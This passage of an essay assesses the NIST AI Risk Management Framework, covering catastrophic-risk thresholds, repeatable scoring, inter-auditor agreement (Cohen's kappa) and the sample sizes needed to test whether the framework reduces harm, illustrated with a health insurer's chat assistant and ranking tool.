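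The principle is right, and the insurer's emergency test applies it on a small scale by treating the assistant as unsafe until 3,000 conversations have shown otherwise. The principle is much harder to apply to the disasters that Wasil and colleagues have in mind. One of their illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. They give no time period for it, and no number of test conversations could establish that a model meets it. They propose adding evidence about a model's inner workings and training, but they wrote in 2024 that research on inner workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen the case that a model is safe. A regulator would have to either enforce the limit strictly, which would in effect ban the most capable models, or enforce it loosely and accept arguments it could not check.

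#### Repeatable results

Two competent assessors can apply the AI RMF to the same system and reach different conclusions. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, rate the AI RMF as highly dependent on the assessor. In their alternative, an assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 by inspecting files such as configurations and build logs. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a rating of how feasible each type of attack is, so the same scores always produce the same ratings.

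The method was tested on five open-source projects. Raising a selected group of controls to the top score lowered the overall index from 198 to 184 in one project and from 324 to 266 in another. The rules guarantee that a stronger control never makes an attack look easier, so these drops mainly confirm that the rules work as designed and are not evidence that either project became safer. A person still chooses the scores from 0 to 3, so some of the disagreement may move to that step. The method also covers only attacks, and an unfair ranking can't be detected from a configuration file.

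Repeatability can be measured for behavioural harm too. Suppose two auditors each sort the same 20 records from the insurer's file into "shows a result" and "paperwork only". They agree on 16 (80%), and each puts 14 in the first group. Two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

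A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.52 is low enough that the auditors should write clearer criteria before either of them grades the rest of the file.

#### The case for flexibility

Despite their criticisms, Ee and colleagues recommend that developers start with the AI RMF. They argue that good governance and monitoring help even with risks nobody has seen before, and that outcomes such as "a deployed system is valid and reliable" stay relevant as the technology changes. A detailed catalogue from January 2023 would have needed rewriting almost immediately. A focus on outcomes should also help organisations avoid "checklist compliance", in which staff tick off measures without asking whether they work.

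This is a good argument against one compulsory list for everybody, but a weak one against having any list. Computer security has a general framework and a detailed catalogue from which organisations pick what suits them. Health insurers could do the same for chat assistants, with an industry body that publishes specific tests and minimum results and revises them every year. Auditors could then check against those, and the AI RMF could stay as general as it is.

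### Does any of this reduce harm?

NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation of the framework, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to future work, and encourages organisations to check periodically whether the framework has helped them manage risk. It also lists nine expected benefits, including better processes, clearer documentation, more information sharing and greater capacity for testing. A fall in the number of people harmed is not among them, so an organisation could gain all nine benefits without harming fewer people.

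The wider research is limited. Irigoyen and colleagues' July 2026 overview concludes that current approaches to AI risk assessment are often theoretical or specific to one field, and lack broad testing in real organisations. Neither GAO's review of federal assessments nor the Arlington red-teaming exercise set out to measure whether fewer people were harmed. GAO examined what the assessments contained, not what they achieved, and the Arlington results remain unpublished.

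There is better evidence that testing can expose fixable harms. The study of the hospital algorithm, for example, led to a redesign that removed most of the bias in existing records. But the study dates from 2019, years before the AI RMF existed, so it supports careful measurement rather than any particular framework.

The framework would be difficult to study properly. Careful companies are more likely to adopt it, which would make it look effective even if it did nothing. Adopters also look harder for harm, and the extra cases they find would make the framework look useless or even harmful. The insurer's monthly check of hospital admissions, for instance, will find injuries that its competitors never count. Researchers would have to measure harm the same way at every company, ideally from hospital records. A regulator could also choose at random which insurers adopt the framework this year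 and which adopt it next year.

They would also need a lot of insurers. Take the higher estimate for the emergency advice, 0.24 serious injuries a year at each insurer, and suppose that following the framework halves it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of insurers needed in each group for one year is:

2.8² × (0.24 + 0.12) / 0.12² ≈ 196

Few regulators could recruit almost 400 health insurers. A harm that happens often would be easier to study. If the framework cut the share of high-need members who miss a nurse's call from 60% to 40%, the same kind of calculation shows that a study would need about 95 such members in each group. Members of one insurer all depend on the same ranking, so researchers would still need a fair number of insurers, but probably far fewer than 400.

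Until somebody runs such a study, the insurer can count what its own tests prevented. The rejected ranking would have missed 192 of the 420 high-need members with heart failure. The nurses' old lists, which replaced it, also miss some of these members. The insurer should count those too, because rejecting the ranking helped members only if the lists miss fewer.
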